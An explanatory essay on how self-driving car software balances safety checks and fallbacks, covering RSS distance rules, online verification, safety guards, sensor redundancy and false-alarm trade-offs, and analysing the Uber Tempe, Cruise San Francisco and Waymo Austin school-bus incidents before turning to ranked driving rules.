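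The required distance depends heavily on the parameters. Doubling the response time from half a second to one second increases it from 20.3 to 29.3 metres. With the half-second response time, it falls to 16.8 metres if the car can count on braking at 8 m/s². If the car follows another at the same 12 m/s and engineers assume that the leader never brakes harder than 8 m/s², the minimum gap is 11.3 metres. If the leader then brakes at 10 m/s², that gap is 1.8 metres too short in the worst case. Engineers could avoid this by assuming that the leader can brake extremely hard, but the car would then have to treat every moving vehicle as if it were standing still, which would make normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values.

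The proof of the rule is by induction, starting with a car at a standstill and at a safe distance. Whenever the distance becomes unsafe, the car must limit its acceleration during the response time and then brake at *b* or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The formula leaves exactly enough room for this response, so a car that is safe at one moment is still safe at the next. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a formal verification of the distances for cars moving in the same direction and for cars approaching each other.

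RSS also avoids some of the arbitration problems described in the last section. The car calculates a separate limit on its own acceleration for each road user and obeys the lowest, as DAMN did with maximum speeds.

### Pedestrians hidden from view

The formula works only once the car has detected someone. Where the sensors can't see, RSS requires the car to allow for an object at any position and any possible speed, except where that would be "unreasonable". Limits on the hidden object's speed define what is unreasonable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply this to a child behind a parked car, and say the self-driving car may assume that the child won't suddenly cut in front of it.

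How fast the car may go depends on the maximum speed it must assume for a pedestrian. Suppose someone is standing behind a van, 1.5 metres from the car's path. If the car may assume that nobody will step out, it can pass at 12 m/s. If it must allow for a person walking at 1.5 m/s, she would reach its path one second after becoming visible. With a response time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², and ignoring the acceleration terms and the car's length, the car can stop or get past her in time only if it is travelling at 6 m/s (13 mph) or less. If it must allow for someone running at 3 m/s, she would reach its path by the end of the response time, so no speed is low enough.

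Mobileye defends the weaker assumption. It argues that on a street lined with parked cars, the safest car would drive slowly enough to stop for a child on a fast electric bike, but that this would block traffic and no human drives that way. It wants regulation to define how much risk is reasonable. Its description of human driving is fair, but driving faster saves time for the passengers and the traffic behind them, while most of the remaining danger falls on people hidden behind the parked cars.

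The assumption also affects what the proof means, because RSS calls a road user responsible for an accident only if it broke the rules for a proper response. If a hidden child runs out faster than the parameters allow for, the car might hit the child without being "responsible". Koopman's complaint about crashes that companies call unavoidable applies here too, since a more cautious parameter would have slowed the car before the child appeared.

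### Verifying an escape before every move

A minimum distance determines when the car should brake, but the car may also need to steer or merge between other vehicles. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich developed a more general method, in which the car constantly plans an escape and checks that it is safe. Their *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) tested the method on critical urban situations recorded in real traffic. The car carried out only safe trajectories, even when its planner was unaware of other traffic and all the protection had to come from the checker.

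Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, set out a later version of the cycle:

1. The planner proposes a comfortable trajectory that avoids the most likely movements of other road users.
2. The checker computes every area that those road users could legally occupy in the coming seconds.
3. It finds the last point on the proposed trajectory from which the car can still escape a collision.
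4. From that point, it plans a fail-safe trajectory that ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable area.
5. If both parts pass, the car may follow the proposed trajectory up to that point. Otherwise it continues with the last trajectory that passed, including the escape at its end.

The guarantee again builds up from one cycle to the next. The car starts at a standstill, and whenever a check fails, it always has an escape that it verified earlier. If the danger clears during the escape, the car can verify a new proposal and return to normal driving.

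To plan an escape, the software first tries braking, which Pek and Althoff say passengers usually prefer, and considers swerving into another lane only if braking isn't enough. For a car driving straight ahead, their formula for the sideways acceleration is 2*s*/(*t* − *δ*)², where *s* is the sideways distance, *t* the time to collision and *δ* the steering delay. If the tyres allow 8 m/s² in any direction, the car must move 3 metres sideways, and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and the steering 0.2, a car travelling at 12 m/s needs 12.6 metres to stop and 12.8 metres to swerve, so swerving gains nothing. At 30 m/s (67 mph), it needs 65 metres to stop but only 32 to swerve. On a motorway, a car that is too close to stop may therefore be able to escape only if the next lane is clear.

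Pek and Althoff tested their version on a BMW 7 Series and fed it random steering and acceleration commands as the "intended" motion. They also ran it on recordings of dense urban traffic to see how often it would intervene, and report that it didn't make the car overly conservative.

Pek and Althoff criticize RSS for assuming that other people follow common-sense rules, but their own approach relies on a related assumption. Their paper, *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, promises "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules. The prediction can adjust to an individual who breaks them, but it may not adjust in time if someone suddenly crosses against a red light. Although the approach doesn't cover all human behaviour, it improves considerably on RSS by checking against all legal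 movements and planning a way out of each situation.

### Guarding an end-to-end model

An end-to-end model is a good candidate for a checker because nobody can find a safety rule by reading its weights. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) placed a guard between the vehicle's controls and the output of TransFuser v6, a driving network that combines camera, lidar and radar data. They left the network unchanged.

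The guard applies five rules, covering obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering at speed. Each rule sets one limit, either on the steering command or on the combined throttle and brake command, which runs from −1 (full braking) to +1 (full throttle). The guard picks the permitted command closest to the network's output. If the network outputs +0.3 and the pedestrian rule allows at most −0.4, the guard changes the command to −0.4, so the car brakes, and leaves the steering unchanged. An engineer can see afterwards which rule caused the change.

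For obstacles, the guard checks a corridor around the network's planned path, using a stopping distance similar to the one in RSS. A fixed box in front of the car would be simpler, but it would trigger braking for parked cars at the kerb and oncoming traffic on bends. When the network is clearly steering around something, the guard narrows the corridor to avoid blocking the manoeuvre. This helps prevent emergency braking from stranding a car halfway around a cyclist, the problem described in the last section.

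On long-tail benchmarks, which concentrate on rare situations, the guard raised the task completion rate by 15 per cent and cut safety-critical collisions by up to 53 per cent, while the overall driving score stayed the same. These results are encouraging for a program that needs no training, but even in the best case roughly half of the safety-critical collisions remained.

### Two industrial designs

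The conventional, safety-certified half of NVIDIA's system does its own perception and planning. The end-to-end half uses Alpamayo, a model that takes in images and text and outputs driving actions. NVIDIA intends Alpamayo for rare, complicated situations.

NVIDIA's product description doesn't explain how the car chooses between the model and the conventional half when they disagree. The conventional half could only approve or reject the model's trajectory, it could propose its own and have a third program score both, or it could take over only after a fault. The choice of design would affect how much room the car leaves a pedestrian. If the model plans to pass her at 1 metre and the conventional half would leave 2, a checker with a 0.8-metre minimum would approve the model's trajectory, but a rule that always picks the wider clearance would reject it. A buyer therefore can't judge how much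 protection the whole car offers from the safety certification of one half.

Mobileye has published more about its selection rule. It argues that a majority vote among three systems works for a yes-or-no question, such as whether to brake, but not when one system proposes turning left, another turning right and another going straight on. Mobileye therefore gives the three systems different jobs. The primary and the fallback are self-driving systems that can each produce a trajectory, and the guardian only checks whether the primary's is acceptable. The car follows the primary's trajectory if the guardian accepts it and the fallback's if not.

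For yes-or-no questions, this gives the same answer as a majority vote. Suppose the camera is the primary, radar the guardian and lidar the fallback. If camera and radar agree, they are the majority. If they disagree, lidar's answer must match one of theirs, so following lidar also means following the majority.

Mobileye extends the comparison to error rates in a slide. If each system fails with a probability of at most *ε*, and the failures are independent, the combination fails with a probability of the order of *ε*², because at least two systems must fail for the car to go wrong. This happens if the primary errs and the guardian misses it, if the guardian catches the error but the fallback also errs, or if the guardian wrongly rejects a good trajectory and the fallback then errs. The probabilities of these cases add up to 3*ε*² − 2*ε*³, the same as for a two-out-of-three vote. If each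 system fails once in 1,000 decisions, the combination fails about three times in a million.

The slide and the blog post don't explain how the guardian decides whether a trajectory is acceptable, and that test matters more to a pedestrian than the selection rule. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) refer readers to a separate paper for the technical details. Their goals are for the whole system to go at least as long between failures as human drivers do and to eliminate unreasonable risk.

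### Shared blind spots

A checker that relies on the planner's perception data can correct a bad decision, but it won't detect a pedestrian missing from that data. The guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues built has this weakness because it gets objects and road layout from the same network whose commands it corrects. If the network doesn't detect a pedestrian, the pedestrian rule stays inactive. To partly compensate, the guard can also brake for any solid object that radar detects on the planned path, whether or not the network has recognised it.

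The obvious remedy is to give the checker separate perception, as Zoox does. The checker's perception can be much simpler than the planner's, because it needs to detect that something is in the way but not identify it. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a main path in which several AI models vote on what is there, and a fallback path that uses simpler, non-AI algorithms. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) builds the separation into the planner itself. The planner may choose only actions that leave the car a safe fallback, and that fallback must rely only on a separate set of measurements in case the main perception fails.

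Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes developing two completely separate self-driving systems, one that perceives the road through cameras alone and another that uses lidar and radar. Mobileye argues that the chance of both systems missing a critical object is the product of their individual chances of missing it.

That multiplication is valid only if the systems fail independently. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the safety work behind BMW's first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They illustrate the benefit of independence with a made-up example in which a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. Over 1,000 encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice. Allowing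 for the uncertainty in such small counts, they estimate the sensors' failure probabilities at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the failures are independent, two or more sensors miss the pedestrian in only 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters. Showing the same thing by testing the complete car would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as much data.

Suppose that heavy spray blinds all three sensors at once in one of every 10,000 encounters. The vote then fails at least ten times in 100,000, about nine times as often as calculated. The test would probably not reveal this, because 1,000 encounters have only about a 10 per cent chance of including such a case. Werling and colleagues start by assuming independence and analyse dependent failures separately, because the low calculated failure rates would not be credible otherwise.

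The Munich method assumes that the car detects obstacles as soon as they come into view. A second set of sensors makes that more likely, but even if the two sets are fully independent, neither can detect a pedestrian who is still hidden behind a parked van.

### The cost of false alarms

A more sensitive checker misses fewer pedestrians but brakes more often when there is no hazard. Sudden braking can throw passengers forward and cause a rear-end crash. Suppose a self-driving car at 12 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² for a shadow, with a human driver 10 metres behind at the same speed. If the driver takes a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², she hits the stopped car at 6.8 m/s (15 mph). Had the self-driving car braked at 4 m/s², she would have stopped in time.

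Because real emergencies are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them. If a car needs emergency braking once every 100,000 kilometres and each of its three sensors triggers a false alarm once every 10,000 kilometres, one sensor alone would cause ten unnecessary emergency stops for every necessary one. Braking whenever any of the three raises an alarm would cause thirty. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* reports the same threefold increase as an argument against that approach.

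Requiring two sensors to agree removes most of these false stops, but then the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian whom only one sensor detects. Choosing such a rule shifts risk between people, because missed detections mostly injure people in front of the car, while false alarms mostly endanger its passengers and the people behind. Before its fatal crash in 2018, Uber went as far as suppressing hard braking to avoid false alarms.

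Milder or later interventions can ease the conflict. In Mobileye's design, when a guardian wrongly rejects a trajectory, it hands control to another full driving system, which may continue at the same speed. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues make some interventions gradual, so that a red light detected with low confidence limits the car's acceleration instead of stopping it abruptly. Pek and Althoff delay the escape maneuver until the last moment at which it would still work. Many apparent dangers will have passed by then, but the remaining interventions may have to be harsher than earlier ones would have been.

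A checker can reduce uncomfortable braking as well as collisions. *SafetyNet* (2021) compared a machine-learned planner with and without a fallback layer in simulation. The layer reduced collisions by 95 per cent, close calls by 40 per cent and uncomfortable braking by 92 per cent, but increased overly passive driving by 29.5 per cent. The main triggers for intervention included trajectories that left the road surface, came too close to other vehicles or required impossibly abrupt steering, so the layer was often replacing something worse than a firm stop. These figures come from one planner in simulation, and a checker will look less useful if the planner is already good.

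### When stopping is dangerous

Most fallbacks stop the car, which can be dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway, on a level crossing or beside a fire. Pulling over can also be the wrong response, as in 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi did so and dragged a pedestrian who was underneath it.

One solution is to make the backup good enough to keep driving. Engineers call a system fail-operational if it can continue safely for a while after a part has failed. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) describes a design with two processing paths. The full path provides all driving features, including comfort functions, and has no safety rating, while the reduced path is built to the highest automotive safety rating. The reduced path has its own simpler perception and planning and runs all the time, so it can take over immediately. It must still be able to reach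 a sensible stopping place, and each added capability makes it harder to verify.

*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) presents a design called Daruma, which runs several driving channels at once and compares their outputs. It gives each channel a safety score, and when the outputs conflict, the car switches to the channel with the best score and keeps driving. This avoids many unnecessary stops, but it brings back the weaknesses of weighted voting, because someone has to decide how much weight to give each sign of danger. The design also helps only if at least one channel has interpreted the situation correctly.

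A car can pass every local safety check and still end up somewhere it shouldn't be. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing checkers focus on avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable surface. The framework adds a test of whether the car can still complete its trip after a command, including reaching the remaining checkpoints and keeping out of restricted areas. This also affects pedestrian safety, because a car that stops on a crossing and can't continue can force people to walk around it through moving traffic.

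*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) adds fallback layers to the arbitration graphs described earlier. If a newly planned trajectory fails its check, the car first tries to continue the last one it planned, which is often enough to get through a brief software fault without braking. If that trajectory is no longer safe either, the car carries out a final fail-safe trajectory without checking it, because it has no further fallback. In simulated scenarios based on a test track in Karlsruhe, the layers prevented collisions even when a behaviour issued unsafe commands.

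## Crashes and violations in which subsystems worked against each other

Conflicts between subsystems have also caused harm on public roads. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its software held back emergency braking. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. In 2025 and 2026 Waymo cars in Austin, Texas, stopped for school buses and then drove past them while the buses' stop signs were still extended. Official documents describe all three cases in enough detail to trace which subsystem took priority and why.

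### Tempe, 2018: emergency braking held back

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crossing. A Volvo XC90 controlled by Uber's experimental ADS was approaching at about 44 mph. The operator, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data. The table condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

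| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
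| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering round no longer possible; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm; plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The sensors detected the pedestrian about 350 feet away, which left plenty of room to stop, but the software handled the handoff from classification to prediction badly. Whenever an object's label changed, the predictor discarded the record of where the object had been and relied on what objects with the new label usually do. Vehicles and bicycles in a lane normally travel along it, and "other" objects stay where they are. The designers had given pedestrians outside a crossing no assumed destination, so the software could predict that she would cross there only from her movement,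 and only while she was labeled a pedestrian, which she never was. She walked steadily across the road for more than four seconds while the software repeatedly discarded her earlier positions.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the ADS had recognised an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³ (a rate called jerk). A rule called action suppression then made the car withhold braking for one second while the software checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. The car gave the operator no alarm when that second began.

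After that second, the ADS would brake as hard as its limits allowed if this could still prevent the collision. If it couldn't, the car would sound an alarm and slow down gently. Uber had ruled out hard braking that would only make a crash less severe, so the car could brake much more weakly in a slightly worse emergency. The delay could also make a collision unavoidable, because a car at 43 mph covers 19 metres in a second.

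Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the suppression because it was worried that false alarms could set off extreme manoeuvres. The worry had some basis. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit the test car, though rear-end crashes can have causes other than needless braking.

Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when suppression began. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from that instant, it would have hit her at about 18 mph instead of 39. But under the jerk limit of 5 m/s³, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and by the same rough arithmetic the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. So allowing the car to brake to soften the crash would have achieved little on its own. With the 20 m/s³ jerk limit that Uber later adopted, the impact speed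 would have been about 23 mph.

Volvo had built the car with its own automatic emergency braking (AEB), which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber's cars switched it off whenever Uber's automated driving system (ADS) was driving. Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB two reasons. The two systems' radars operated on the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to prioritize commands if both systems told it to brake. Uber avoided the conflict over braking commands by disabling Volvo's AEB, but its own ADS had weaker emergency braking.

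Volvo simulated what its AEB would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 variations the car missed her because slowing down gave her time to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo produced these results itself and assumed ideal sensors. The results also seem slightly optimistic given the system's stated limits: it could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, and could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph. A car travelling at 44 mph would still hit at 16 mph after that reduction. However, when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal. Together, the simulations and the track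 test suggest that Volvo's AEB would probably have prevented the death or at least made the impact much less severe.

Volvo's system would also have warned the operator 2.5 seconds before impact, whereas Uber's only alarm came 0.2 seconds before. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. It found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. Uber's design relied mainly on the operator for emergency braking, yet the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one a few months before the crash.

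Uber changed nearly every step in this sequence before it resumed testing in December 2018. The predictor now kept an object's history when its label changed and allowed for people crossing anywhere. The ADS no longer suppressed braking and would brake even if this could only make a crash less severe. Uber moved its radars to another frequency, kept Volvo's AEB active, and worked out with Volvo when each system has priority. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided it, but this tested only the case the changes were meant to fix. Uber also reported no rise in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, and balancing missed hazards against needless braking is harder at 45 mph.

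### San Francisco, 2023: a correct stop undone

The failure in the Cruise crash came after the emergency braking had finished. On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan pulled away from a traffic light side by side. A pedestrian was crossing on the far side of the junction against her signal. She got across the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel, and stopped 1.78 seconds after impact.

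About a twentieth of a second later, the car set off again and dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) pieces the sequence together from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned.

The command to move came from the post-crash response. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a Collision Detection Subsystem that detects an impact and determines whether the car should pull over out of traffic or stay put. This depends on factors such as who else was involved, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. In this crash, the subsystem misclassified a frontal impact as a lateral one and commanded the car to pull over.

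It made that mistake because it relied on object tracking from just before the impact. The woman was by then so close that the car's body hid much of her from the lidar, and the software last classified her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the car reached her. The emergency stop hadn't needed a classification, since the car brakes for any occupied space directly ahead, but the next part of the software required both the object's identity and its location. A mapping error also helped to set the car moving.

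The car stopped dragging the woman because its software responded to wheel slip, not because a subsystem detected a person. Her body was resisting the car's movement, which made the left front wheel begin to spin. The software treated this as a fault, entered a degraded mode and brought the car to rest 8.8 seconds after the first impact. Without this response, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time. Remote staff connected within about five seconds, when the car was already pulling over.

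Koopman objects to both the idea behind the manoeuvre and its execution. The industry calls the intended end state a "minimal risk condition", but the standard that defines the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if another action would be safer. He thinks a car that has probably just struck a pedestrian and then lost track of her should at least need approval from remote staff before it moves again.

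He also finds earlier faults. While the woman was crossing the robotaxi's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. About 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, its forecasts for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the software didn't consider collisions between other road users. When she entered the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead, immediate braking would have avoided hitting her, but the car sent its braking command half a second later.

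Cruise's staff called it unrealistic to expect a car to track a pedestrian through such a sequence. They may be right about the forecast, since many human drivers would not have anticipated a person being thrown sideways out of the next lane. But the same argument doesn't excuse the decision to drive off again, because the investigators Cruise hired accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have continued without finding out what had happened.

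Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, after a decision by California's Department of Motor Vehicles, and a week later filed a recall covering 950 units of its software. It reported that the car would have stayed where it was with the updated software. From past driving data and simulations, it estimated that the old software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If all 950 cars had driven 100 miles a day, that would mean about one such collision every three and a half months to three years. A fault like that is too serious for a company to ignore, but its test drivers would probably never encounter it.

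### Austin, 2025–26: moving off too soon

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station aired video of a Waymo car driving around such a bus, according to Michigan Public (2025). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an evaluation of about 2,000 Waymo cars on 17 October, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Austin's school district then reported a series of violations. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* notes that in one of them a car passed the bus while a student was still in the road.

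In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes an almost pure case of feature interaction. The cars had long had a function that keeps them from obstructing "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses, and it had not caused this problem before. A software release in August 2025 left that function unchanged but altered how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

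Waymo identified the behaviour in October, updated all its cars between 5 and 17 November, and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The update was meant to stop cars from prioritising getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo knew of no collisions.

Early signs suggested that this fault was only part of the problem. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, the last of them on 14 November. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software following school bus* reports that by 5 December the district had counted 20 illegal passes and had issued its latest citation after the date of the fix. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district had asked Waymo to halt operations around schools during pick-up and drop-off until it could guarantee its cars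 would obey the law.

The case of 12 January 2026 had a different cause. An empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of an undivided road, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The car was the first vehicle to stop. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), it then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended.

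The November update couldn't have prevented this. It ranks waiting for an active bus above keeping traffic moving, but that ranking matters only if the software classifies the bus as active, and the agent had been asked whether it was. Waymo's cars are supposed to be free to reject such advice, but this one, which had behaved correctly until then, acted on it. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't explain why the agent gave that answer or how the software weighed it against what the car's cameras detected.

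If an agent wrongly answers "yes", the car waits a little longer behind a parked bus, but if the agent wrongly answers "no", the car may drive into a child. An obvious safeguard would be to let the car proceed only when the agent's answer and its own sensors agree that the signals are off, and to ask a second agent when they don't. This would sometimes leave a Waymo blocking a lane unnecessarily, which seems acceptable on a street where children are boarding a bus.

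NHTSA opened a recall query, its procedure for checking whether a recall has worked, on 6 November 2026. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo reported that every car had the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour near school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The NTSB's investigation was also unfinished; as of September 2026, it had not determined a probable cause. (NHTSA is separately investigating a collision in January 2026 in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, as NHTSA (2026) records.)

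The fix could have sharply reduced the number of violations per encounter with a bus, even though most incidents came after it. The period before the fix lasted a few months and the period after it nearly a year, with federal agencies and a school district watching closely. The later incidents do show that the update left some causes in place, which the January case had already suggested. Waymo has heard nothing from the citation office, but this is weak evidence that the violations have stopped, because schools close for the summer and a citation depends on someone recording the car and following it up.

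### Leaving a safe state on bad information

In San Francisco and Austin, the car correctly stopped, but another rule then set it moving again. In Tempe, the ADS detected the emergency, but a rule kept it from acting. Each rule had a sensible purpose, but it depended on a fact about the people outside the car, such as where a pedestrian was or whether children were boarding, and the software got that fact wrong. These failures could happen without anyone at Uber, Cruise or Waymo deciding that pedestrians matter less.

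Subsystems can also work against each other when no component has failed. Uber's ADS reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and Cruise's investigators found no hardware or software failure, only that the software's design didn't cover what happened. To find such hazards, engineers have to check what each rule does when its inputs are wrong, especially whether it can cancel another subsystem's correct protective action.

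One remedy is to require more evidence to end a protective action than to start it, which commitment conditions in arbitration graphs can do. Such a condition would have kept the Cruise car stopped until somebody had accounted for the pedestrian it had been tracking. Waiting a minute for a remote agent would have done very little harm on that city street, which had a 25 mph limit, though staying put isn't safe everywhere.

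I have less confidence in the human backups. Uber's operator was looking at her phone, Cruise's remote staff connected too late, and Waymo's agent gave the wrong answer. People can do these jobs better, but in each case the software was set up so that one person's lapse or a few seconds' delay removed the last protection.

### How often such conflicts happen

These cases can't be used to calculate a rate. They are known in detail because something went badly wrong and an agency asked for the data. Nobody has published a comparable count of the times when suppressing a false alarm prevented a rear-end crash, or when pulling over after a collision kept a second car from running into the first.

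The few available figures don't show what share of stopped school buses Waymo cars pass illegally. Waymo cars in Austin averaged 1.5 school-bus violations a week up to 20 November 2025, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. That would be a failure rate of 1.5 per cent if they met 100 stopped buses a week, but 0.015 per cent if they met 10,000. The count also doesn't show how they compare with human drivers, five of whom passed the same bus as the Waymo car on 12 January.

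A rough crash rate can be calculated for Tempe because Uber's fleet had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. One fatal crash in that distance gives a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of one per 100,000 miles to one per 22 million. Even this wide interval understates the uncertainty, since the route was singled out only because the crash happened there. Cruise's range of 10 million to 100 million miles is the closest to a proper estimate, but it covers only one fault in one version of its software.

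## Ranking goals that cannot all be met

Uber's software in Tempe did not brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe. In effect, once a collision was unavoidable, it treated hitting the pedestrian at 20 mph as no better than hitting her at 40. A planner that can't meet all its goals needs a better way to compare options, and engineers mostly use weights in a cost function, hard constraints or a ranked order of goals. The choice of method also affects ordinary driving, in which saving passengers a few seconds often means leaving less space for someone on foot.

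### What a second is worth under weights

Suppose a pedestrian is walking along the edge of a road without a pavement while cars come the other way. A self-driving car can pass her immediately with 1 metre of clearance, or wait for a gap in the traffic and leave 1.5 metres. Its cost function adds 10 points for every metre of clearance below 1.5 and 1 point for every second of delay, and the car chooses the option with the lower total. Passing immediately adds 5 points, so the car waits if the delay is 4 seconds but passes immediately if it is 6. A 2-point comfort penalty for the extra braking would make it pass immediately even when the wait is only 4 seconds.

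These weights make 10 centimetres of clearance worth one second, whether or not the engineers thought of it that way. Raising the clearance weight to 100 points per metre delays the switch until the wait exceeds 50 seconds, but the car would also wait up to 10 seconds to gain 10 centimetres. Every penalty engineers later add for the passengers' benefit shifts the balance again, as the extra comfort vote did in DAMN.

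Weights have the advantage of always producing an answer. They also account for the size of each gain and loss, so the car won't hold up traffic for ten minutes to give someone one more centimetre of space.

### When every option breaks a constraint

A hard constraint cannot be traded off against other goals. If the planner may consider only trajectories that keep the car at least 1.5 metres from the pedestrian, the car waits until there is enough room, however long that takes. This works as long as at least one trajectory satisfies every constraint.

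Suppose a pedestrian steps out 7 metres ahead of a car travelling at 12 m/s, with no room to steer around her. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², it hits her at 5.7 m/s (13 mph). If it doesn't brake, it hits her at 12 m/s. Both trajectories break the constraint against collisions, so a planner that accepts only compliant trajectories rejects both without ranking them and returns nothing. Engineers can leave such cases to a separate emergency braking system, or they can turn the constraint into a very large penalty, which means using weights again.

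Ranking the goals lets the planner choose a trajectory in both situations. In a lexicographic order, the planner compares trajectories on the highest goal first and considers a lower goal only if the trajectories tie on every higher goal, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second.

| Method | Pedestrian at the roadside, full clearance after 60 seconds | Pedestrian 7 metres ahead, collision unavoidable |
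|---|---|---|
| Weights (10 or 100 points per metre) | Squeezes past | Brakes, if the impact penalty exceeds the comfort penalty |
| Hard constraints | Waits | No trajectory |
| Ranked order, safety first | Waits | Brakes |

### Rules, violations and priorities

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) present the most developed ranking of driving goals in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv, and used the method on its cars.

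The ranking starts with complete outcomes, each of which includes the movements of the car and of everyone around it. A rule *r* is a function that gives each outcome *x* a number *r*(*x*), zero or higher, measuring how badly the outcome violates the rule. Zero means full compliance. No outcome counts as infeasible, because a car facing only terrible options still has to pick the least bad one.

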